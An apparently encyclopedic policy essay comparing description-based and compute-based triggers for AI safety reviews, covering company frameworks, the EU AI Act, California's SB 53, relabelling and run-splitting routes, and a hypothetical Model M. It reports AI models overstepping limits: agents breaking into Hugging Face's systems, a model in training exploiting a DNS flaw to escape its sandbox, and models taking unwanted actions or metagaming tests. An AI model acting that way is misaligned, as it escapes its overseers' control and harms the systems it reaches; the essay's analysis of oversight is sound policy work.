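# Whether AI safety reviews should be triggered by what a training run does or by how it is described

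## What a safety review trigger is, and how a training run comes by its description

In AI development, a safety review is a structured examination of a model, training run or deployment that can delay, restrict or stop it. A training run is one continuous job that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Large developers start far more jobs than anyone could examine this way, so company rules, and increasingly laws, set conditions that make a review mandatory. These conditions, called triggers, do not determine what the review concludes.

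Triggers fall into four broad kinds. A description-based trigger depends on a category that the developer assigns, such as "frontier model" or "major release". A compute-based trigger depends on how many arithmetic operations the training used, and a capability-based trigger on what the resulting model can do in tests. A function-based trigger depends on what the run does, including what it rewards, which tools and networks it gives the model, and how it changes the model's behaviour. Under a description-based trigger, relabelling a run can remove the duty to review it, even if the run itself hasn't changed.

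Developers write many of these conditions themselves. After the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how each intends to manage catastrophic risks from its models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed all twelve against 65 criteria, observe that new legislation increasingly builds the frameworks into reporting requirements. The terms a company defines in its framework can therefore take on legal weight.

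### How a model is made, and where a review can fall

The first stage of training, usually called pretraining, teaches a model to continue text. University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) illustrates this by comparing how two versions of one small model, Ministral-3-8B, respond to a prompt from someone who feels overwhelmed at work. The base version, which has only been pretrained, continues the text because it hasn't been taught to treat the prompt as a conversation. The other version has also been through post-training, which covers all later training. You can therefore learn rather little about how a particular version behaves from the family name it shares with others.

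Post-training usually starts with fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, often on worked examples and with far less compute than the original training. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, and the training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. An attempt at a coding task can be a long series of commands in a terminal, so the model may already be acting on real computers during training, well before anyone has "deployed" it.

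Developers also use distillation, in which a student model, often a smaller one, learns to imitate a teacher. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, says the technique is now common in the post-training of frontier models. RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* describes a version that spread in 2026. The developer trains several specialists, each with its own fine-tuning and its own RL. A general student then attempts tasks, and for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, the training moves its probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. The student learns much of what the specialists learned through RL, but its own run may never have rewarded it for solving a task, so examining only that run would not show where the behaviour came from.

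After training come internal use and release, and here the vocabulary gets slippery. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), "development" means designing, training, fine-tuning and applying safeguards, while "deployment" means releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. A company whose own engineers use a model for their daily work has deployed it on that definition. In ordinary speech it hasn't, since no customer has touched it. (The difference has consequences for outsiders: the two OpenAI incidents in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* both involved models that the public never had.)

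A review can happen at any of these points. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three early company policies included evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances from one to the next. OpenAI had already required an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend) before broader staff use of Astra, its flagship model of September 2026.

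Gates of this sort are triggered by a change of stage, which somebody has to notice. OpenAI's research stage covers training, testing and using models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). Its internal deployment stage begins when employees use models for practical work. If a few researchers start using a half-trained model, still in its sandbox, to fix their own code, that use fits the descriptions of both stages.

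### The trigger and the safeguards that follow

A trigger is distinct from the protections that follow it, though the two are easy to confuse, partly because companies announce them in the same documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates the parts fairly clearly. If a model reaches the capability level that OpenAI calls High, the company will not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the next level, Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Reaching the capability level is the trigger, the advisory group's assessment is the review, and the sandboxes, monitors and access limits that result are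 the safeguards.

These parts can fail independently. A company can hold every review it should and still approve every run without real scrutiny. It can also have a strict review process and excellent safeguards but not apply them to a run that needed them, because nobody thought the run qualified for review.

What a safeguard covers can also depend on how the work is described. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, explained that the company's monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier RL training runs, and had not extended to every job in which a model used tools. The new rule covers all RL training and all evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI's September guidelines on safe training, published as a proposal for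 careful development, apply to RL training but not to internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

### Who writes the description, and what they gain

The people who want to do a training run are the first to describe it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how this works with Control Room, the central system OpenAI announced in November for tracking and halting research jobs. When a researcher starts a job, such as an RL experiment, an evaluation or a data-processing task, the job's code requests an identifier. If the job involves a model acting as an agent, OpenAI requires a link to an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough. From then on, Control Room can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

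A run therefore gets its description before it has done anything, so the description is a forecast. The team that writes it knows the most about the work and would also lose the most from a delay.

More people join in as a launch approaches. In 2024, OpenAI advertised for a programme manager whose duties included running pre-launch safety reviews and gathering input from research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff. These staff have different interests and may prefer different words. A lawyer probably cares what a statute calls the model, while a product manager cares what customers will call it.

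Describing a training run in a way that keeps it outside the safety requirements mostly saves a team time and compute. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference is running a model, rather than adjusting its weights), and acknowledges that its tighter security brings great cost and delays to frontier research. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said that people can't proceed with their work until training runs meet the requirements. Teams therefore have an incentive to describe their runs so that the requirements don't apply, though this doesn't show that any team has chosen its words for that reason.

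Some incentives encourage people to make a run sound significant, though. Researchers usually need to show clear improvements on benchmarks to get published, and companies like to announce new generations of models. The same run could easily be described as a breakthrough in the paper and as a routine experiment on the internal form.

### Avoidance, evasion and honest mistakes

Relabelling is any change in how a developer describes a run, model or deployment, or in how it divides the work into parts, that stops a trigger from applying, whatever the developer's motive. The term covers at least three situations.

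In lawful avoidance, a developer escapes a duty through an arrangement that complies with the wording of the rule. In unlawful evasion, the duty applies and the developer breaks the rule, typically by misstating or concealing the facts that make it apply. In honest misclassification, the developer unintentionally chooses the wrong category, perhaps because the category is vague or because the description was once accurate but nobody updated it.

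Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, concentrate on the awkward strip between avoidance and evasion, for which they use the established legal term "avoision". They study the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, and count a manoeuvre as avoision only if it passes three tests:

- it complies with the letter of the law
- it nevertheless runs contrary to the law's intent
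- it makes economic sense, for instance because it saves compliance costs

Without the second test, every response to a rule would look like gaming. A developer that trains a smaller and less dangerous model to stay under a threshold avoids a duty, but it also does more or less what the lawmaker wanted.

On the third test, Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. Firms therefore have an incentive to practise avoision, which lets them escape the compliance costs while keeping to the wording of the rules to reduce the risk of a fine.

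Some misclassification is less than honest. Yew and colleagues point out that data collected for research sometimes ends up in commercial products, either by design or because large organisations lose track of where their data came from. A firm that knows this can move work into its research arm and not ask where the results go. Yew and colleagues call this wilful blindness, and from outside it would look just like an accident.

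The terms "lawful" and "unlawful" don't fit company frameworks well. An employee who misdescribes a run to an internal safety group has broken a company procedure, and the company may have broken a public promise. Whether anyone has broken a law depends on whether a statute has adopted the framework's terms.

### Three tiers of escape

Yew and colleagues sort the manoeuvres by how much of the law a firm gets out of.

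A firm would avoid the AI Act most completely by staying outside its scope. The Act covers systems that a firm places on the EU market or puts into service there, and systems whose output is used there. A firm could run its model elsewhere, give the output to a human outside the EU, and argue that only the human's decision reached the EU.

Exemptions, the next tier, lift some or all of the duties. The Act exempts AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Since the text does not clearly exclude commercial research, a firm could organise work aimed at the market as R&D.

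In the last tier, the firm accepts that the law applies and aims for a lighter category. For example, a company that makes a "substantial modification" to someone else's high-risk system can inherit the original provider's duties. If the company steers the system with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, it may get much the same effect and still argue that it made no substantial modification.

Yew and colleagues say that they have found little documentation of such conduct under the AI Act so far, and that courts have yet to interpret the law and may close some of these routes. Much of their evidence comes from older episodes in other industries. The taxonomy is best read as a list of routes firms could take, and it doesn't show how many have taken them.

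It also carries over to the training of frontier models, and to companies' internal rules, though Yew and colleagues didn't build it for them. Five redescriptions come up again and again:

| Redescription | Usual tier | Why the words can be true |
|---|---|---|
| Internal instead of deployed | Scope | No customer has access |
| Evaluation instead of training | Scope | The job leaves the weights unchanged |
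| Research instead of product | Exemption | The team wants to learn something and has planned no launch |
| Update instead of new model | Lighter category | The base model is the same |
| Several small runs instead of one | Lighter category | Each job has its own start, end and compute count |

The match is loose because the tier depends on the rule. A model described as "internal" is out of scope if the rule covers only public releases, but under OpenAI's three stages the description only changes which protections apply. "Evaluation" is accurate as long as the weights don't change, but the model may have the same tools as it would in an RL run, and if someone later selects the best transcripts and trains on them, the evaluation has become the first step in a training run.

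The practices in the last two rows have ordinary engineering reasons. After OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, it hoped to use the same base model for more RL runs and for future GPT-6 models, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The results could defensibly be called either updates or new models. A developer that trains eight specialist models and merges them has carried out at least nine runs, whether or not any rule gave it a reason to count them separately.

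### An invented example: Model M

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains Model M with 8×10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the unit used to count training compute. It then starts a reinforcement learning (RL) run on Model M that uses another 3×10^25 FLOP. The run rewards the model for completing coding tasks and gives it a terminal and network access. Only the developer's staff will use the resulting model. The developer hasn't tried RL on this scale before and wants to learn what it produces.

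Here are five descriptions of the run, all of them truthful:

- "An update to Model M."
- "A research experiment in reinforcement learning for coding."
- "Work on an internal tool, with no external deployment."
- "A fine-tuning run of 3×10^25 FLOP."
- "RL that brings a model's total training to 1.1×10^26 FLOP and rewards it for getting results through a terminal with network access."

All five descriptions are literally true, so they would all pass a check for honesty. "A minor update" would be harder to defend, because the run adds more than a third to the compute already used. The developer could also stop the job twice, save the weights each time, and restart, then truthfully describe the work as three runs of 10^25 FLOP each.

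## The case for letting the developer's own categories decide

Before Model M's new run starts, somebody at the developer has to pick one of those five descriptions, or something like them. Supporters of description-based triggers can point out that the researcher who submits the job already knows whether it is an experiment, an update or preparation for a launch, while nobody knows yet what the finished model will be able to do. A trigger that uses the researcher's category can therefore apply before training starts, whereas a capability test can't be run until there is a model to test.

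Using the developer's own categories also saves work. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an assessment begins with automated tests and can proceed to "deep dives", which include expert attempts to break the model's safeguards and laboratory studies of whether the model helps people do biological work. The company also writes that it now deploys better models more often, because advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training. Such a developer can't run a laboratory study for every training run that slightly changes a model's weights. It has to sort the runs first, and it can do so by the categories its teams already use to plan budgets, staffing and launch dates.

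The more interesting argument is that developers have the expertise to interpret their own test scores. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) explains that the company bases decisions about training and deployment on much more than scores from fixed tests. Its staff also look at warnings that monitors raise during RL, at how models behave in internal use, and at results from "auditor agents", AI systems that keep altering a task until the model under study misbehaves. In one study, OpenAI looked at models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test instead of the task) and found, perhaps surprisingly, that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. People who know about results like this can judge how much a score is worth for a particular model, and it's hard to see how a lawmaker could have written that judgement into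 a rule a year earlier.

A case from July 2026 is an example of this kind of judgement. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees with limited access to a model trained for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and improved the model's training. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) adds that the persistence that let the model work for long periods, including on mathematical research, also gave it more opportunities to take actions its users didn't want. A trigger that relied only on the existing tests would not have gone off. But staff noticed the problem when the model was already in use, so the case supports giving experts the power to stop a model later more strongly than it supports letting the first label decide whether a review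 happens.

### The wording of company frameworks

OpenAI's 2025 framework, the second version of the document, casts a wider net than you might expect from a company writing its own rules. It applies to "any new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, if no existing report on safeguards already deals with the risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally
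- any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, "including significant agents deployed only internally"
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights, that makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable
- incremental updates or distilled models "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

Calling a model "internal" or an "update" does not necessarily exempt it from safety review. OpenAI can also apply its framework to a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, if the company's forecasts suggest a severe risk before external deployment.

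Most of these examples depend on an adjective or an adverb, though, and the last one seems circular, because finding out that an update has brought an unexpectedly large increase in capability requires measuring the capability, which is what coverage is supposed to trigger. According to a footnote, if OpenAI has determined that a model does not reach High capability, versions that it fine-tunes, distils or quantises (stores with less precise numbers) from that model ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This seems sensible for a compressed copy but much less safe for a long RL run, whose purpose is to make the model better at something.

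When it isn't clear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision, which is a strength because a named group is then accountable for it. But someone has to bring the question to the group first, and a researcher who is sure that a job is a minor update won't see any ambiguity to report.

The 2025 wording still seems to be in use. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach in May, and the company announced in August that it would revise it. In November, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described the framework as the basis of OpenAI's testing.

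Since May OpenAI has also had a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which exists to meet legal requirements and so covers the models that California's and the EU's laws define. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI points out that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on the legal compute thresholds, so a model could fall under one document and not the other. The newer document partly closes the gap for updates. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company must consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating, and must revise them if later training changes what a model can do.

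California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", but large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they determine that a modification is substantial enough to need a report. This is close to a statutory version of the view in this section, since the company chooses the test but must publish it. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only the developer's staff use doesn't need such a report, although a large developer must still address catastrophic risks from internal use in its framework.

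The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties a risk assessment to the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model get another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. The company again has to decide what "meaningful" and "material" mean. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, names three internal bodies that may review Google DeepMind's response when a model reaches an alert threshold: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council.

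### OpenAI's wording in 2026

OpenAI changed its rules several times in 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July and its model Astra began to show unusual skill at cyberattacks. The company's announcements are a good test of description-based triggers because it wrote them quickly and about work it had stopped.

In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its "latest models intended for deployment". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shortened this to "deployment-focused" training. Under either wording, the scope of the pause depended on what the company planned to do with a model after training. A team can train a model purely to learn from it and later decide that it is good enough to release. "Deployment" can also mean different things. *Safety cases for frontier AI* describes "many possible types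 and degrees of deployment", from access through a programming interface to open release of the weights. OpenAI's phrase could include or exclude a model meant only for its own engineers, and it was up to OpenAI to decide.

There is still a decent reason to use intention. A model on its way to release will soon reach many more people and systems than an experiment will, so a developer with limited time could reasonably start there. OpenAI also didn't rely on intention alone, and described two other stops in the same post. It kept its "largest planned frontier RL run" on hold, a category based mainly on size. Straight after the Hugging Face incident, when it was most worried, it had also paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. That stop depended on what a run could do, so calling a run "research"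 wouldn't have exempted it.

The September proposal moves from a pause to a standing requirement. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI treats as an aspiration for now. The requirement covers any run that counts as "frontier", but that word could refer to the most capable model, the largest run, or whatever exceeds a legal threshold, and OpenAI's other documents already use it in more than one way. A team could also take "continuing" to mean that a run may start before the documentation exists. The proposal left enforcement to OpenAI, which was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

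Safety cases offer some support for relying on the developer's categories. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument about deployment "in a given context". Someone has to describe that context, and usually only the developer can. Even a strict review therefore depends on the developer's description at some point. The practical questions are how early the review relies on that description, and whether the description can end the review before anyone has examined the training run.

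By November, OpenAI had applied part of the idea more broadly. The safety-case rule Raj describes for agentic research jobs isn't limited to "frontier" runs, and OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that the system behind the rule connects every research job in which a model produces output. A team still has some room for interpretation in deciding which safety case its job belongs to.

### Stages that depend on access

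OpenAI defines its three November stages of research, internal deployment and external deployment partly by what a model can reach, so they are more than labels. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the difference between the first two stages. During research, frontier models train in environments with several layers of isolation and no connection to the live internet. During internal deployment, employees can let a model use the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, and OpenAI relies more heavily on the model's alignment and on live monitoring.

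This makes relabelling less attractive. Suppose a team wants its model to answer questions on Slack and fix code in the company's repositories. It could keep calling the work "research", but under the research rules the model can't reach Slack or the repositories. Somebody would have to open a connection, which is a technical change others can look for. Describing a connected job as offline won't help either. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI automatically stops a job if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

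The arrangement has gaps. The ban on internet access covers frontier models, so whether it applies still depends on which models are called "frontier". A model can also do plenty of useful work inside a sandbox, so it may move to a new stage without any new connection to mark the change. And a model may alter its own access. IT之家 reports that on 20 September a model in training exploited a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. The description of that run as isolated was then false, though nobody had relabelled anything. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

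### Model M under these categories

If Model M's developer used OpenAI's rules, its five descriptions would lead to different results. The table assumes that Model M itself was below the High capability level.

| Description of the run | 2025 framework | September proposal | November stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update to Model M | Covered if capability rises "unexpectedly" | Applies if someone counts the run as frontier RL | Leaves the stage open |
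| Research experiment in RL | Covered if forecasts justify an early check | Applies if someone counts it as frontier | Research, so no internet if the model is frontier |
| Internal tool | Covered if it is a "significant" agent that advances the frontier | Leaves the type of training open | Internal deployment once staff use it for practical work |
| Fine-tuning run | Ordinarily no additional measures | Easy to overlook, since the words omit RL | Research |
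| RL past 10^26 FLOP, with terminal and network | Probably covered as an agentic system | Almost certainly applies | Conflicts with offline training if the network reaches the internet |

The August pause would also have treated the two descriptions differently, because only the internal tool was intended for deployment, if use by staff counts. SB 53 would not require a transparency report as long as no third party could use the model, whatever the developer called the run.

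A defender of the framework would fairly object that the table makes it look more mechanical than it is. The run is the same in every row. If the developer's version of the Safety Advisory Group had the full facts, it would ask whether the resulting model had a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, and its answer shouldn't depend on how the team had described the run. The general test in OpenAI's framework allows this. The label causes problems earlier, when someone decides whether the group needs to hear about the run, because a busy reader who sees "fine-tuning run" on a form has no reason to ask for more.

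The developer could improve this approach by keeping its categories and also requiring the fifth description for every large RL run. This would take a few minutes, since the team already knows the compute total, the rewards and the tools, and it would preserve the role of expert judgement. It would also give up some of the original position, because the category alone would no longer decide whether a run is reviewed.

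### Why outsiders might trust the developer's choice

The main objection is that the party under review chooses the category that determines whether there is a review. Business Standard observes that much of today's safety testing still happens inside the companies that build the models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for instance, consists of the company's own leaders. This arrangement can go wrong even if everyone is honest, because a team under pressure may sincerely find the less burdensome description more natural.

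Supporters reply that reputation, published commitments and the law all limit how far a developer can abuse its own categories. Reputation limits developers most when people can use the model. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model, outsiders could at least try the model and argue about the label. They can't do that with Model M, which no customer will use, and they may never learn that the run took place.

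Published frameworks have had some visible effect. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the later pause the first time the company had halted parts of its development over safety concerns. The public promise seems to have made it harder for OpenAI to carry on as usual, though the company might have slowed down anyway after the Hugging Face break-in.

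Evidence about the model's capabilities, though, triggered the Astra promise. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirms that the company designated the model as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, after further evaluations. The episode is therefore good evidence that written commitments can bind a developer, but it does little to support letting the developer's descriptions decide when those commitments apply. It also showed how a commitment can fall behind schedule. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. In mid-August, when preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might already have reached that level, OpenAI was still only planning the update.

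Outside assessors could make up for some of what the public can't see. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to internal material that can include training data, unfinished models and monitoring systems. METR will concentrate on OpenAI's largest RL run, and Apollo will see selected models, some of them unreleased. This is much more than outsiders usually get, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Assessors with this access are well placed to check how OpenAI handles the work it considers important, but they might not see a run that OpenAI had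 wrongly filed as unimportant.

The law is the remaining constraint. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, and that prospect probably makes people more careful about what they write on a form. SB 53 also forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they comply with their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives Model M's developer a good reason not to claim publicly that it reviewed a run when it didn't, but it gives the team much less reason to write the fifth description on an internal form instead of the first, because both are true.

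## The case for counting training compute

Model M's new training run uses 3×10^25 FLOP, however the team describes it on the form. The main advantage of a compute-based trigger is that the team can't lower that number by rewording the description. The team may still have some choice about what to count, since the model's total training compute is 1.1×10^26 FLOP. Much of the argument about compute rules is about whether to use the figure for the new run or the total.

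### Why compute could work as a first filter

Regulators need an easy way to separate the few models that might cause large-scale harm from the many that almost certainly won't. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for this.

Training compute is a number that developers can estimate in two ways. They can multiply the number of chips (N) by the running time in seconds (L), each chip's peak speed (H) and the share of that speed actually achieved (U), which gives C = N·L·H·U. For many language models they can instead use C ≈ 6·P·D, where P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the second formula to a model with 3.8 billion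 parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and get about 7.5×10^22 FLOP.

Both formulas can be used before a model is finished. A company has to reserve chips and set a budget before a large run, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use. A law can therefore require it to notify a regulator before training starts.

Training compute also helps predict what a model will be able to do. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used in training and the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Lower loss usually brings better performance on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that this argument relies on a chain of three imperfect correlations (compute with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk), and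 they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

One argument for counting training compute is that it is hard to fake. A developer could adjust a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less useful. But a developer that cuts compute while keeping the same architecture and training algorithm gets a weaker model, which is probably also less dangerous.

The argument depends on the developer keeping the same algorithm. Heim and Koessler regard efficiency improvements as natural progress, which seems right for the field as a whole. It's less clear for a single company, because the compute count is the same whether the company adopted an efficient method to save money or to stay below a threshold. If the resulting model is as dangerous as the one the company would otherwise have trained, adopting the method to stay below the threshold would probably meet the three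 tests that Yew and colleagues set for avoision.

Finally, compute costs money, so a threshold mostly exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, using optimistic 2024 rental prices for chips. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also counts sparing small companies, universities and individual researchers as an advantage of such thresholds. This advantage shrinks as chips get cheaper and a fixed threshold starts to cover smaller organisations.

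### What the EU counts

The EU AI Act has two compute thresholds, and the lower one, 10^23 FLOP, is only a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a model trained with more compute than that probably counts as a "general-purpose AI model" if it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech would still not count, because it can't do a wide range of tasks.

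The more important threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses "systemic risk". Its provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market) must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

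The provider must estimate the total training compute before the main pretraining run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring the total for as long as the model is in development or use, in case later training raises it above that threshold.

A provider may contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than its compute suggests. The provider bears the burden of proof, its duties continue while the European Commission decides, and it can't succeed by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe enough. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission may also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the model's compute is below the threshold.

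Developers have some discretion over what goes into the total. The general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It doesn't count compute used for evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), failed experiments that added only to the staff's knowledge, or training auxiliary models that score another model's answers.

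This produces odd results when developers train several specialist models and then combine them, as many now do. If a developer merges the specialists' weights, the guidelines count the compute used to train each specialist. If it distils them into a student model, the guidelines count the compute used to generate private training data for the student, but not the compute used to train the specialists. Two teams could start with the same eight specialists, end up with similar general models and report quite different compute totals.

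RL raises a similar question, because most of the compute may go into the model's attempts rather than the weight updates that follow. A study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, also called *Training Compute Thresholds* and co-authored by Heim (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. The system used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 to train on it, so a rule that counted only weight updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count any computation whose results depend on the model's current state, which clearly includes the coding attempts in Model M's run.

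The guidelines aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they set out the interpretation the Commission will use when enforcing it.

### Later training, and who does it

The guidelines treat further training by a model's provider differently from training by somebody else. When a provider continues to train its own model, it legally remains the same model, whether the training happens before or after release. Calling that training an "update" therefore has little benefit, because the provider's duties already cover updates and require it to assess systemic risks continuously throughout the model's life.

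As a rule of thumb, the guidelines treat a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original posed systemic risk, the guidelines presume that the modified version does too, and the company takes on the corresponding duties. The European Commission expects few modifications to reach this level at present and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

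If a company doesn't know how much compute the original model used and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

The guidelines don't specify whether successive modifications should be added together, which matters if a company wants to split its work. A regulator could reasonably argue that three planned instalments are one modification, but the text offers little support for that argument.

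### The American thresholds

California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer later applies to the model. A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by stopping just below it, naming the result, and training it further under another label.

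The law also defines a company as a "frontier developer" only if the company itself has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the definition. Someone who does a small fine-tune of another company's very large model doesn't become one.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 went further on distillation, covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law, which should mean that subsequent fine-tuning and RL count in New York too. The distillation clause is still interesting as drafting because it depends on where a model came from as well as how much compute it used.

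Two earlier American texts handled later training less well. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models above 10^26 operations but left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered a fine-tuned model if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations. But Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, read this test as applying only when the starting model was already above 10^26. On that reading, a developer could have avoided the test by starting with a model just below that figure, however much fine-tuning it added.

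### Model M, whole and in parts

The measured increase in Model M's training compute depends heavily on these details. The RL run adds 37.5% to the original 8×10^25 FLOP. If the developer splits the run into three equal parts of 10^25 FLOP, the first adds 12.5% to the compute already used, the second 11.1% and the third 10%.

| Rule | Whom it binds | One run of 3×10^25 | Three runs of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
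| EU presumption, 10^25 | Model M's developer, if the model is on the EU market | Model M was over the line already | Same |
| EU one-third rule | Another company that modifies Model M | Caught at 37.5% | Caught only if someone adds the runs up |
| EU fallback, 3.3×10^24 | Another company that can't learn or estimate Model M's compute | Caught | Each run caught separately |
| California, 10^26 | Model M's developer | Caught at 1.1×10^26 | Caught in the third run |
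| Vetoed California bill | Model M's developer | Missed, since Model M started below 10^26 | Missed |
| Pretraining only, as Heim and Koessler advise | Model M's developer | Missed | Missed |

Splitting the run doesn't help the developer in California. After two parts the total is exactly 10^26, and the law covers only totals greater than that, so the third part puts the model over the threshold. In the EU, the developer's own runs don't need to reach any new threshold, because Model M passed 10^25 long ago.

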